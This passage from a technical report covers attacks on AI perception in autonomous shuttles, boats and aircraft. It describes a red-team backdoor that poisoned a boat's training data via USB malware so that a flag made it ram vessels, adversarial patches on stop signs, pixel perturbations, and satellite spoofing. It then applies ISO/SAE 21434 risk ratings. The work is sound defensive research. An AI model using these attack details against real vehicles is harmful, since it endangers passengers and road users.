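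There is little published evidence from rail to test this reasoning, and there appears to be no published experiment in which researchers attacked a train's obstacle detection. Even ordinary performance has only recently had a common benchmark. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026) describes itself as the first set of benchmarks for rail perception. Its five tasks include finding the track, detecting objects and marking vegetation, which it identifies as the tasks that differ most from their road equivalents.

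Reviewers have also paid more attention to other modes than to trains. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 papers with an emphasis on transport. Their search terms covered cars and aircraft but not trains or ships, and they excluded security from the review. A lack of reported attacks on trains is therefore not evidence that their models are robust.

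### Red-teaming an uncrewed boat

Shipping has a detailed public test of a real vessel. *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2023) proposes RED-AI, a five-step framework for red-teaming, in which testers imitate an attacker with the owner's permission. The testers agree the scope with the owner, gather information and build a threat model, attack the AI, report the results with suggested remedies, and test again after the owner has made changes.

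The framework was applied to Bauza, an experimental uncrewed boat that the University of Plymouth operates for the Royal Navy. An operator normally controls it over a satellite link. If the link fails, a detection model takes over, using images from the front camera. If the model detects an object, the boat loiters until the operator reconnects. Otherwise, it continues its mission.

This arrangement creates an AND node in the attack tree. For the boat to hit another vessel under the model's control, the link must fail and the model must fail to detect the vessel. Walter and colleagues note that communication losses can be frequent and long, so an attacker may only need to wait for one, as the shuttle's attacker could wait for roadworks.

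While gathering information, the testers also found that the boat had no defences against adversarial attacks, no checks on the images entering the model and no second type of sensor to support the camera. Some software that the developers used had known vulnerabilities, although updates could fix most of them.

The most successful attack was a backdoor. The testers used malware on a USB device to alter the training images and labels, and most of the antivirus programs they tried did not detect the malware. It could also alter the data that developers use to check the model, in which case they may not notice the backdoor before the boat goes to sea.

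The trigger was a multicoloured flag. The boat seemed to work normally until the flag came into view on another vessel. The model then stopped recognising the vessel, and the boat crashed into it. For the riskier tests, the researchers used a smaller boat with the same software and controlled the throttle manually.

They also tried triggers ranging from an A4 sheet to a 2-by-1-metre PVC panel. Larger and brighter triggers worked from farther away, while camouflage patterns were less effective. Sunlight from behind the boat made the trigger easier for the model to detect. Salt and water droplets on the camera housing weakened both the attack and normal detection. The researchers left precise measurements of these effects to later work, so the trial shows that a physical trigger can work at sea but not how often.

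A separate model that searched the training data for poisoned images had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.71. If 1,000 images were poisoned, it would find about 710 of them and wrongly flag about 97 clean images. That would help an investigator, but the roughly 290 it missed might be enough to keep the backdoor in place.

Walter and colleagues consider an adversarial patch one of the most likely attacks because the attacker doesn't need access to the model or its training data. But the evidence for this attack is weaker, because they added the patch digitally to an image, and even without the patch the model was only 57% confident about the vessel due to rain, waves and difficult light.

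The researchers also changed individual pixels, which reduced the model's confidence that it had detected another vessel from 82% to below the 30% needed to report it. An attacker would have to make such changes inside the boat's camera feed, at up to 60 images a second. The researchers point out that anyone with that much access could probably take control of the boat in a simpler way.

These results come from a small boat that relied on one camera. A cargo ship with radar and a crew might detect the other vessel despite the flag, but it would need much more distance to avoid a collision.

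### Finding the runway

Many airliners can already land automatically. *LARD* (2023) explains that the existing method is expensive for airports and reduces the number of landings per hour, so airliners use it only in bad weather. In good visibility, the pilot must see the runway from a set distance. Developers hope that a camera and a detection model can help guide the aircraft instead. *LARD* provides runway images for training and testing such models.

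Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, attacked two versions of a common detection model. One was the standard version. The other had mathematical limits on how strongly its internal layers could react to a change in the image. Such a limit, called a Lipschitz constraint, requires that

‖*g*(*x* + δ) − *g*(*x*)‖ ≤ *L*‖δ‖

where *g* is the constrained network, *L* is a constant and δ is again the attacker's change to the image *x*. If *L* is small, a small change to the image can cause only a small change in the network's output. The researchers left the part of the model that draws boxes around objects unconstrained, so the limit does not guarantee correct detection.

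The white-box attacker had a budget of ‖δ‖ = 1, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. This is enough to change one colour value in one pixel from zero to its maximum, or to make much smaller changes across many pixels. The attacks targeted 1,000 runway images from flight simulators and about 2,000 photographs of roads.

The table gives their scores out of 100. The score falls when a model misses objects or reports false ones. A detection counts only if its box overlaps the correct one by at least 50%.

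| Attack | Runway, standard | Runway, constrained | Road, standard | Road, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 94.8 | 79.8 | 76.8 |
| Disrupt the labels | 2.6 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 65.3 |
| Disrupt the boxes | 1.6 | 20.3 | 27.5 | 70.4 |
| Create false objects | 4.3 | 45.8 | 21.1 | 74.0 |
| Hide real objects | 16.0 | 47.7 | 32.7 | 75.9 |

Before the attack, the standard model was better at finding runways than road users, but under attack it was much worse. Runway images usually contain one very small object, which may make them easier to disrupt, although the two models also had different training data. A carmaker's robustness score is therefore a poor guide to how the same type of model would perform in an aircraft. Railways should be equally cautious because the study included no rail images, even though staff from the train manufacturer Alstom and the French railway company SNCF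 worked on it.

The attacker in this test would need to alter the image between the camera and the model. A threat model in which the attacker paints the runway would need a different test.

Switching from simulated to real images can increase a runway detection model's error more than an attack does. In *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*, Li, Angelov and colleagues (2024) trained a model on both clean and attacked images. Its average error on simulated images was 19.5% without an attack and 21.4% with one. On real images, the figures were 26.3% and 29.0%. The switch to real images therefore added about 7 percentage points, compared with 2 or 3 for the attacks.

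The comparison favours the model because the same algorithms generated the attacks for training and testing. The test also included only 103 real photographs. Even so, the comparison suggests that a team shouldn't rely on simulated runways alone.

### Staying on the taxiway

A wrong detection in one image doesn't show whether the aircraft would leave the pavement. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) examined this in a flight simulator. A Cessna 208B taxied at 5 metres a second while a camera on its right wing took one image a second. Software reduced each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels, and a small neural network turned it into a rudder command.

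In 400 ordinary simulations, the aircraft was never more than about 1 metre from the centreline after 20 seconds. The researchers then searched for the smallest image changes that could push it more than 10 metres away. For each image, one program found the pixel changes that would turn the rudder furthest left or right, and another chose the direction. The second program looked for a sequence of directions, because a small turn at one moment might set up a larger one later.

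The search found no way to force the aircraft off the taxiway with brightness changes of up to 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.028, about seven levels on the usual 256-level scale, it found a sequence of changes that forced the aircraft off in 26 seconds. At 0.040, this took 11 seconds.

Random changes were much less dangerous. The researchers tried 5,000 for each image and kept the most disruptive, but even with a limit of 0.035 the aircraft stayed within 5 metres of the centreline.

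At 0.035, the successful sequence steered the aircraft right, then sharply left, and made it cross the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. When the researchers repeated the attack from other starting points, the aircraft reached the edge only if it crossed in such a gap. The attack had also darkened the taxiway's edge lines. These details suggest physical hazards to test next, such as worn paint, skid marks or a puddle over a line.

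In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), a simulated aircraft with a camera-based controller left the runway without any attack when it started from certain positions, especially those near the runway's edges. An airport worker who knew of such a weakness could exploit it by choosing where the aircraft begins to taxi, so the threat model should include such weaknesses.

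### Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation

An attacker must reach a particular place to target cameras or markings, but radio interference can affect many vehicles across a wide area. For satellite navigation systems such as GPS, the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), distinguishes between jamming, which stops a receiver from locking onto the satellites, and spoofing, which uses counterfeit signals to give it a false position or time.

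A jammed receiver will usually report that it has lost its position, while a spoofed one may report a precise position that is wrong. The shuttle's fallback would therefore probably respond to jamming, but might not respond to spoofing unless the software compared the position with lidar data or the wheels' rotation.

The aviation industry has good evidence that interference is common. Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* reports that incident data from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, contained 67% more jamming incidents and 193% more spoofing incidents in 2025 than in 2023. The increase in signal losses may have slowed. AIN (2025) reports that they rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024, whereas IATA (2026) found only a slight rise per 1,000 flights in 2025, though it expected some late reports.

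The number of incidents is much less certain than the trend. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), quoting the magazine Aviation Week, attributes to EASA a count of about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach. It also gives an estimate that the true number is 50 times higher, which would be about 300,000.

Workshop slides from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO (2026), also suggest that pilots report only a small share of interference incidents. In monitoring data up to May 2026, pilots had reported between 2.6% and 8.1% of the interference. If those rates applied everywhere, the true number of incidents would be about 12 to 38 times the number reported.

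Reporting rules also make comparisons difficult. EASA publishes advice that airlines should report all spoofing but may choose not to report jamming that had no effect on safety. Reports of spoofing could therefore grow faster than reports of jamming partly because airlines leave out more of the jamming.

Automatic data avoid some of this problem. Aircraft broadcast a score from 0 to 11 for the reliability of their position, where 11 means an uncertainty of no more than 7.5 metres and 0 means more than 20 nautical miles (37 km). EASA looks for areas where the scores of many aircraft drop from good to below 7. It also looks for positions that would require an impossible speed, which may indicate spoofing.

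The effects of spoofing can persist after an aircraft leaves the affected area. ICAO describes 397 transatlantic flights that encountered spoofing over the Black Sea. About 74% had a score of at least 7 again once they left the affected area, but about 10% still had a score of 0 when they reached the Atlantic. A threat model that covers only the time an aircraft spends within the transmitter's range would miss the continuing effects on that 10%.

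All these figures are for aviation. An aircraft at an altitude of 10 km has a line of sight to transmitters up to about 360 km away, while buildings may shield a vehicle in a city. The figures therefore don't measure how often a shuttle, train or ship would encounter interference, but they do show that it happens outside the laboratory, so a team can't dismiss it.

### How a false position reaches an AI model

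A false satellite position can affect whether an aircraft uses its runway detector's output, even though it doesn't directly change that output, which is based on images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes software that uses the aircraft's position and orientation to check whether a vision-based landing system is within its operational design domain.

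In the experiment, researchers added effects such as fog and blur to 2,212 simulated runway images but left the position data unchanged. This check could not detect the damaged images, so the researchers evaluated other monitors that might. They did not test genuine images with false position data.

Spoofing could make an aircraft that is too far to one side appear to be on the normal approach path. The camera's monitor could then accept images taken from an angle absent from the model's training data. If the false position were outside the approach path, the monitor could reject a correct detection just before landing. A camera meant to replace satellite navigation during interference is not an independent backup if its monitor relies on the same satellites.

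A false time can also cause errors. EASA lists time shifts among the symptoms of spoofing. If an aircraft is landing at 70 metres a second, software that matched an image with a position from one second earlier would misplace the runway by 70 metres.

A false position can also mislead a system whose AI is working correctly. If a boat used satellite positioning to follow waypoints and its camera model detected only other vessels, spoofed signals could steer it into shallow water. The model would correctly detect no vessels ahead, and the boat would run aground.

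An attacker could also work through the training data, though this would be slower. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that estimates an aircraft's distance and angle from the taxiway's centreline. A developer could train such a model by labelling each image with a distance calculated from satellite data. If spoofing shifted the recorded positions 5 metres sideways, the model could learn the same error and steer the aircraft 5 metres from the line, even at an airport with no interference. The developer could catch the error by measuring the distance to the painted line in a sample of the images.

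## Ranking threats by harm and feasibility

The shuttle team now has a long list of threats, from tape on a lens to false positions in the training data, and it can't test them all at once. Carmakers usually set priorities with a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) that follows ISO/SAE 21434, the security standard they rely on when applying for vehicle approval. They rate how much harm each threat could cause and how easily an attacker could carry it out, then combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5.

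### The steps of a TARA

The team starts with an asset and the property that needs protection. For the shuttle's sign-reading model, that property is integrity, meaning its output must match the signs on the road. A damage scenario describes what happens to road users if the asset loses that property. In this case, the shuttle enters the junction at 40 km/h and hits a cyclist. A threat scenario gives the cause, such as someone making the model miss a temporary stop sign. An attack path lists the attacker's actions, from training a patch on a substitute model to sticking it on the sign.

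The team then rates the impact of each damage scenario as negligible, moderate, major or severe, with separate ratings for safety, finances, operation and privacy, because the same event can be more serious in one category than in another. For example, a traffic cone placed on a driverless car's bonnet stops the service without hurting anyone.

Each attack path receives an attack feasibility rating of very low, low, medium or high. The rating depends most on the path's hardest step. For example, *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (Dantas, Nigam and Ruess, 2020) rates a whole path as needing an expert because one step does, even though another needs only a proficient attacker. When several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the scenario can take the highest feasibility rating among them, which is the example ISO 21434 gives (Breier and Hou, 2026, *Automotive Hardware Attacks*).

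A matrix turns impact and feasibility into a risk value. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the standard's example.

| | Severe impact | Major impact | Moderate impact | Negligible impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low feasibility | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Low feasibility | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Medium feasibility | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
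| High feasibility | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The last step is to choose a treatment. The team could avoid the risk by suspending the service near roadworks until the map is up to date, or reduce it by making the model harder to fool. It could share the risk, for instance through a contract that makes the city inspect temporary signs. It could also retain the risk, as it probably must with traffic cones. If the team shares a risk, or retains one because of an assumption, the standard requires a written reason, which the team can check later.

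### Why a TARA has no rating for exposure

Safety engineers rank accidental failures with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which uses three ratings. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means the people involved can rarely prevent the harm. Together, the ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D having the strictest requirements.

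Suppose low sun makes the model miss a temporary stop sign that isn't on the map yet, and this can happen a few times a year. The severity is S3. The controllability is C3, since nobody on board can brake and a cyclist would have little time to react. The exposure is only E2, so the result is ASIL B. If the situation came up on almost every journey, the exposure would be E4 and the result ASIL D.

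The rarity of the situation has lowered the requirement by two levels. That is reasonable for sunlight, which falls on the sign whether or not the map is out of date. But an attacker can read the city's roadworks notices and wait for one of those few days. If the team copied the exposure rating into its TARA, it would rate the threat as less serious because most days are safe, even though the attacker would act only on the days that aren't.

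The closest equivalent in a TARA is the window of opportunity, which describes how hard it is for an attacker to reach the target for long enough to attack it. A rare condition narrows that window only if the attacker can neither predict nor cause it.

### Two ratings for the shuttle

The standard's most detailed method for rating feasibility scores each attack on five factors, with more points for harder attacks. A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

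The table gives ratings for two versions of the patch on the temporary stop sign. In one, a patch designed on public sign-reading models also works on the shuttle. In the other, the patch works only if the attacker designs it on the maker's secret model. The points come from Breier and Hou's reproduction of the standard's example values, and *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) gives the same values for a month's work and for an expert.

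| Factor | Public models are enough | Maker's model needed |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to one month: 4 | Up to one month: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public: 0 | Strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 11 | 22 |
| Attack feasibility | High | Low |
| Risk with severe impact | 5 | 3 |

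The attacker needs a computer and a printer, which are standard equipment, and the sign stands beside a public road. The formula risk = 1 + impact × feasibility gives the same values as the matrix for a severe threat with high or low feasibility. Severe impact counts as 2, high feasibility as 2 and low feasibility as 1, so the results are 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 and 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. If very low feasibility counts as 0, however, a severe threat gets 1 from the formula and 2 from the matrix.

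The two totals differ only because of the model's secrecy, so the team has to check whether the model is secret. Breier and Hou propose giving no credit for a component's resistance to a hardware attack step until there is evidence of it. Of the ten published attacks on automotive components they examined, seven used a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, and only four included an attack on a cryptographic computation. Someone with a scrapped shuttle may therefore have an easier way to extract the model than breaking its encryption. The team should not count the 11 points for knowledge until the engineers have tried to extract the model themselves.

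The rule about the easiest path causes another problem. Covering the sign with a bag takes a minute and no skill, so its total is 1. If the team puts the bag and the patch under one threat scenario, feasibility is high regardless of how the model responds to the patch, and the patch seems not worth testing. Breier and Hou make a similar point about hardware, where a simpler path can make a sophisticated one irrelevant. Here, though, the two paths lead to different situations, because people are much less likely to notice a patch than a covered sign. The team should therefore write two threat scenarios, one for a sign that nobody can read and one for a sign that only the shuttle can't read.

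### Ratings for vehicles without a driver

L3Pilot's TARA+ method adds a controllability rating to account for who could step in during an attack, which the five factors and the matrix leave out. Benyahya, Lenard and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment Methodologies*, explain that the rating covers the driver and the driving system, and that the method's developers demonstrated it on attacks against lidar, vision sensors and onboard driving computers. If a false lidar obstacle appears on a motorway and the driver has time to take over, the risk is lower than it would be if judged by impact alone. L3Pilot published its analysis in 2019, two years before the final standard, and took parameters for its threat model from an earlier guideline, SAE J3061.

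The shuttle has no driver, so a driver's ability to control the vehicle can't reduce its risk. According to the review, this is why a risk may be low at level 3 and high at level 4, yet most of the methods it compares treat levels 3, 4 and 5 as equally risky.

Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025), in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, try to close this gap. They add the level of automation to the five feasibility factors and score each of the six from 0 to 3. As in the standard, a lower total means an easier attack. In one example, an attacker inserts false satellite data into the vehicle's internal network. The attack's feasibility can be medium for a level 4 vehicle, where an operator may intervene, and high for a level 5 vehicle, where nobody will.

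This works well when an attack produces an alarm, but poorly for the missed stop sign. The shuttle is a level 4 vehicle with a remote operator, so TARA 2.0 would treat the attack as somewhat harder, even though the operator receives no warning and would react too late. Teams should count a human as a safeguard only on attack paths where that person has something to notice and time to act.

TARA 2.0 also adds privacy threats to STRIDE, increasing the number of classes from six to eleven, and allows privacy harm to weigh more in the impact rating. Part of the argument for the change in weighting is doubtful. Benyahya and colleagues criticise the standard for adding up the four kinds of impact with ten times more weight on safety and finances than on privacy. But Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting (2025), in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*,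 attribute that weighting to HEAVENS, another automotive method, and say the standard calculates a separate risk for each category.

The proof of concept applies TARA 2.0 to the driving computer in a reference design for a level 4 vehicle. Microsoft's threat-modelling tool produced 550 threats, which the researchers reduced to 40 threat scenarios by removing duplicates and threats that existing controls could handle. Removing the second group is risky because it assumes that the controls work. Participating vehicle makers and public transport operators confirmed that a three-dimensional plot of the results helped them set priorities. Nobody checked the rankings against attacks on a vehicle built to that design.

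### Ratings for the weaknesses of neural networks

A TARA can also start from the known weaknesses of neural networks instead of a list of assets. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) does this for camera perception in level 3 and 4 vehicles. The researchers, from the FZI research centre and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), run a HARA and a TARA side by side for five limitations. They use a scale of low, medium and high instead of the standard's numbers. The table gives one of their threats for each limitation.

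| Limitation | What goes wrong | Example of a threat | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model fails on things unlike its training data | Someone puts an unfamiliar object in front of the vehicle | Medium | High |
| Efficiency | The model needs a lot of computing power | Flickering lights slow down perception | Medium | Medium |
| Explainability | Nobody can trace why the model gave an output | An attacker causes errors that leave no explanation | Medium | Medium |
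| Plausibility | The model reports physically impossible things | Someone adds an object that makes no sense in the scene | Low | Medium |
| Robustness | A small deliberate change misleads the model | A sticker makes a vehicle look like empty road | Medium | High |

Combining a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) with a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) is useful because the same weakness can appear in both. If a shuttle's model was trained on few images of stop signs in low sun, the HARA would list this as a possible cause of accidents and the TARA as something an attacker could exploit. Training on more of these images might address both risks.

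Some ratings are hard to accept. Pavlitska and colleagues rate the feasibility of poisoning the training data as high because injection is easy. A passer-by can get an altered sign into the shuttle's recordings, but correct labelling by a person would remove most of the effect. The sticker gets a medium rating because the attacker has to be near the vehicle, while the shuttle's patch gets a high one under the standard's points, where easy access counts as only one point of difficulty. In the HARA, the researchers assume that a driver may be able to regain control after implausible outputs, but that there is no driver to fall back on for adversarial inputs. A shuttle team that borrowed the table would have to correct the first assumption.

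Nobody has validated the ratings. Pavlitska and colleagues state that they assigned them by their own judgement, without incident data or a panel of other experts. Their table gives a team good questions to ask about its own models, but its ratings don't answer them reliably.

### Ratings from a catalogue of attacks

Marques and colleagues want to replace some of this judgement with a database. They link STRIDE's six categories to CAPEC, a public catalogue of more than 500 attack patterns that the research organisation MITRE maintains. An analyst picks a category, such as spoofing, and finds the linked attack patterns, which have entries for typical severity, likelihood and required skill. The method, published in October 2026, converts those entries into a risk value.

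The researchers test the new method on an example from the standard, in which an attacker reaches a car's headlamps through Bluetooth. In one scenario, a false signal turns the lamps off at night and the car hits a tree. The standard's example gives this a risk of 4, and the new method gives it a 3. In the other scenario, a flood of messages leaves the lamps on low beam, and both the standard's example and the new method give a risk of 2.

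Marques and colleagues attribute the difference in the first scenario to the way they calculate feasibility, and suggest that their value may be more realistic. The impact rating seems a better explanation. CAPEC rates the severity of the Bluetooth attack as high, its second-highest level, but CAPEC is a general catalogue that describes typical systems, so its rating can't reflect that this signal controls the headlamps of a moving car. If the analyst had entered the highest level, which is appropriate for a fatal collision, the method's own matrix would have given 4.

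The second scenario's result matches the standard's only because of an oddity in how the method scores skill. The method gives 1 point for low required skill and 5 for high, then adds these to the points for likelihood. A higher sum means a more feasible attack, so the method rates an attack that needs more skill as more feasible. If the skill points were reversed, the second scenario would score 3 instead of 2, and neither scenario's result would match the standard's.

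The catalogue still helps a team find attack paths it has overlooked. For the shuttle, these are mainly through the map server, the operator's link and the depot port. The team should make the ratings itself.

### When experts disagree

Most steps of a TARA rely on judgement, so two competent teams can rank the same threats differently. Röttgermann and colleagues, who assess companies' work under the standard, expect different experts to assign different points, and write that "a numerical counting system cannot address those uncertainties." Breier and Hou cite criticism from the car industry that analysts interpret the window of opportunity very differently.

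In the shuttle example, three analysts rate the window of opportunity for the patch differently. One rates it as easy because anyone can walk up to the sign. Another rates it as moderate because the map is out of date for only two days. A third rates it as difficult because they think nobody could attach a patch unseen at a busy junction. Their totals are 11, 14 and 20, which give risk values of 5, 4 and 3.

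In TARA 2.0, experts score themselves from 0 to 1 on certainty, peer review, use of measurable tools and impartiality, and the average is an objectivity index. Recording doubt is honest, but people who misjudge a threat may also misjudge their own objectivity. The method also prioritises threats with a high index, while for attacks on AI it seems better to prioritise those with a low one. If nobody is sure whether an adversarial patch works in rain, the team has a good reason to test it soon.

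A better reply is to make the experts define their terms. The shuttle team could agree that "easy" means an attacker can reach the object from a public pavement at night, and then ask two people to rate each path separately before comparing their ratings. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach to published research in *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles*. They found that papers on camera attacks used such different threat models that their risks were hard to compare, so they applied the standard's criteria to all of them.

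Ranking threats is still useful when analysts disagree, because the disagreement often does not change the result. The three analysts might disagree about whether covering the sign takes a minute or an afternoon, but they would rate its feasibility as high either way.

### When scores look more exact than they are

A total of 22 depends on where somebody chose to set the steps in the scale. In the version that Breier and Hou reproduce, work of up to one month scores 4 points and work of up to six months scores 17. If the patch takes five weeks instead of four, its total rises from 11 to 24, and the risk falls from 5 to 3.

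Even the scale varies between sources. Röttgermann and colleagues reproduce a version, which they also attribute to the standard, that assigns only 1 point to a month and 4 to six months. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) assigns 10 points to six months. The table shows how such differences affect the shuttle's ratings.

| Assumption | Total | Feasibility | Risk |
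|---|---|---|---|
| Patch from public models, as rated above | 11 | High | 5 |
| The same patch takes five weeks to prepare | 24 | Low | 3 |
| Patch that needs the maker's model, as rated above | 22 | Low | 3 |
| The same patch on the scale with 1 point for a month | 19 | Medium | 4 |
| The same patch after someone publishes the pattern | 1 | High | 5 |

The last row is the most worrying. An expert with the secret model might need a month to design the pattern, but anyone could print it afterwards. Breier and Hou note that smart card certification laboratories rate inventing an attack separately from repeating it, and that ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't. AI assistance could have a similar but smaller effect. If it let a proficient attacker do the expert's work, the total of 22 would fall to 19 and the feasibility would become medium.

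The standard's two other methods for rating feasibility are simpler and treat physical attacks much more leniently. One looks only at the attacker's distance, and rates an attack over a network as high and any that needs physical access as very low. The other uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. It calculates

*E* = 8.22 × *V* × *C* × *P* × *U*

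where *V* stands for the attacker's distance, *C* for the attack's complexity, *P* for the privileges it needs and *U* for the involvement of a user. For a physical attack, *V* is 0.20, and Breier and Hou show that the other three values multiply to at most 0.556. *E* is then no more than 0.91, and everything up to 1.05 counts as very low. If the team classed the patch as a physical attack, both methods would give it a risk of 2, compared with 5 under the points system. A team that wanted a reassuring answer could get one without breaking any rule.

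The scores are useful even if nobody treats them as measurements, because the team has to write down why it considers an attack hard, and a reader can then challenge the assumption that matters. The ranking also stays much the same under some changes of method. Röttgermann and colleagues compared the points system with HEAVENS for all 256 combinations of the four factors that both use. The ratings agreed in 189 cases, or 74%, and never differed by more than one level. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they calculated the elapsed time from the other four factors instead of rating it, and gave both methods the same expert judgements.

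The team should report the risk as a range. The patch that needs the maker's model has a risk of 3 to 5, depending on whether the model leaks and whether somebody publishes the pattern. The team should plan for the upper end until it has evidence that the risk is lower.

### Effort is not the chance of success

Feasibility ratings describe the effort an attack takes, not how often it works, though people easily confuse the two. Abouelnaga and Jakobs define high feasibility as an attack path that takes little effort, but they also write that a lower attack potential means a higher likelihood of success. Dantas and colleagues call the same rating the likelihood of the attack path.

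The patch made with public models is easy to attempt, with a score of 11 points, but it may still fail on a wet sign 31 metres away. Altering the driving software through the depot port is much harder, but the altered software would probably work every time. A team that treats feasibility as the probability of success would rate the patch too high and the software attack too low.

Defenders of the method can reply that the standard rates the effort of a successful attack. If the first patch fails, the attacker must spend more time on a better one, and the points for elapsed time go up. This is a fair answer where the attacker can see the failures and learn from them, but an attacker at the kerb sees only whether the shuttle braked.

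The patch can cause harm even if it rarely works. The shuttles pass the sign 96 times a day, so if the patch works on only one pass in twenty, they miss the sign about five times a day. The attacker doesn't have to do anything after the first visit. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on who is crossing at the time.

According to Breier and Hou, earlier research by Schröder and Breier on machine-learning models in automated driving measured damage and effort with separate indicators and concluded that a single value can't express the effort. The shuttle team can follow that example by adding a column for the measured success rate to its list and leaving each entry blank until somebody has run the attack. The team should test the patch from public models first, because it has the highest risk value and requires little more than a month of one engineer's time and a printed sheet.

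## Testing whether an attack changes what the vehicle does

The team's list still has no success rate for the patch made from public models. The team needs to know whether the shuttle enters the junction, which depends on the sign-reading model, the map, the planner, the brakes and how long the error lasts. An engineer could photograph the patched sign and run the photographs through the sign-reading model in an afternoon, but the resulting figure would describe only that component.

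### Turning a threat into a test

A test needs to specify the threat's attacker, action and consequence in enough detail for another team to repeat it. It also needs runs without the attack for comparison, and a decision about how many runs are enough.

The tester who plays the attacker should have only what the threat model allows. For this patch, that means public sign-reading models, up to a month of preparation, an ordinary printer and a few minutes at the sign. If the tester used the shuttle's own secret model to choose the best of twenty patches, the result would apply to a different threat, in which the attacker has that model. Researchers are often vague about these limits. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) often had to infer a paper's threat model from its description of the attack.

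The scenario is the cyclist's junction, with a temporary stop sign, a shuttle approaching at 40 km/h and a dummy on a bicycle. The team should run the test with the sign missing from the map, as it would be during the roadworks, and repeat it in rain and after dark, since the operational design domain includes both.

The team must then decide what counts as a successful attack. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) sorts the usual measures into safety (such as the collision rate), functionality (such as the share of the route completed) and etiquette (such as average acceleration). A yes-or-no result is not enough for the shuttle's test, because the outcome depends on how far away the sign is when the model first detects it. At 31 metres, the shuttle stops gently. At 15 metres, it can still stop before the line by braking at 5 m/s², which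 may throw a standing passenger to the floor. At 10 metres, it brakes just as hard but still crosses the line at about 17 km/h. The team should therefore record the speed at the line and the hardest braking, and agree beforehand which values count as harm.

A track test of a production car shows how much the definition of a successful attack matters. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) describes driving the car past altered speed-limit signs. The car read some signs correctly, read others as the speed the attacker wanted, and ignored some. In some cases its sign recognition froze for about a minute. The researchers counted an ignored sign as a failed attack because they thought a car may do well to ignore a sign that somebody has altered, but at the shuttle's junction, ignoring the sign endangers the cyclist.

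The car might also misread a sign that nobody has altered, so the team needs a baseline. In their laboratory tests, Morgulis and colleagues photographed a clean and an altered version of each sign from the same positions and calculated

success rate = *B* / *A*

where *A* is the number of positions from which the model read the clean sign correctly, and *B* is the number of those from which it misread the altered one. If the shuttle's model read the clean sign from 90 of 100 positions and missed the patched one from 45 of those 90, the attack's success rate would be 50%. A second comparison, with a blank sticker of the same size in the same place, would show whether the pattern matters. If the blank sticker hides the sign just as well, the attack needs no expertise at all.

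The number of runs needed depends on the failure rate the team will accept. After 29 approaches without a missed sign, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 10%, provided the runs are independent. But at 96 passes a day, a rate of 10% would mean nearly ten missed signs daily. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, or about one missed sign a day, the team needs 299 approaches without a miss. Few teams can drive a real vehicle past a sign 299 times in each kind of weather, so most have to do much of the testing in simulation.

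### From the model to the track

Testing usually starts with the cheapest method and adds more of the real vehicle at each stage.

| Stage | What is real | What the team can learn | What the team may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model test | The sign-reading model, perhaps a printed patch | Whether the model misreads the sign | Everything that happens after the model's output |
| Simulation | The driving software | Whether the software still stops the shuttle | Differences between simulated and real light, print and cameras |
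| Hardware in the loop | The software and the onboard computer | Whether delays or dropped images change the result | The same differences in light, print and cameras |
| Track test | The whole shuttle and the printed patch | Whether the shuttle enters the junction | Rare weather and ordinary traffic |

*MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that can run adversarial tests on software alone, on hardware, and on a physical vehicle linked to a simulation. Because the stages share one setup, if an adversarial patch works in one stage and fails in the next, engineers can look for the cause in the part they just added.

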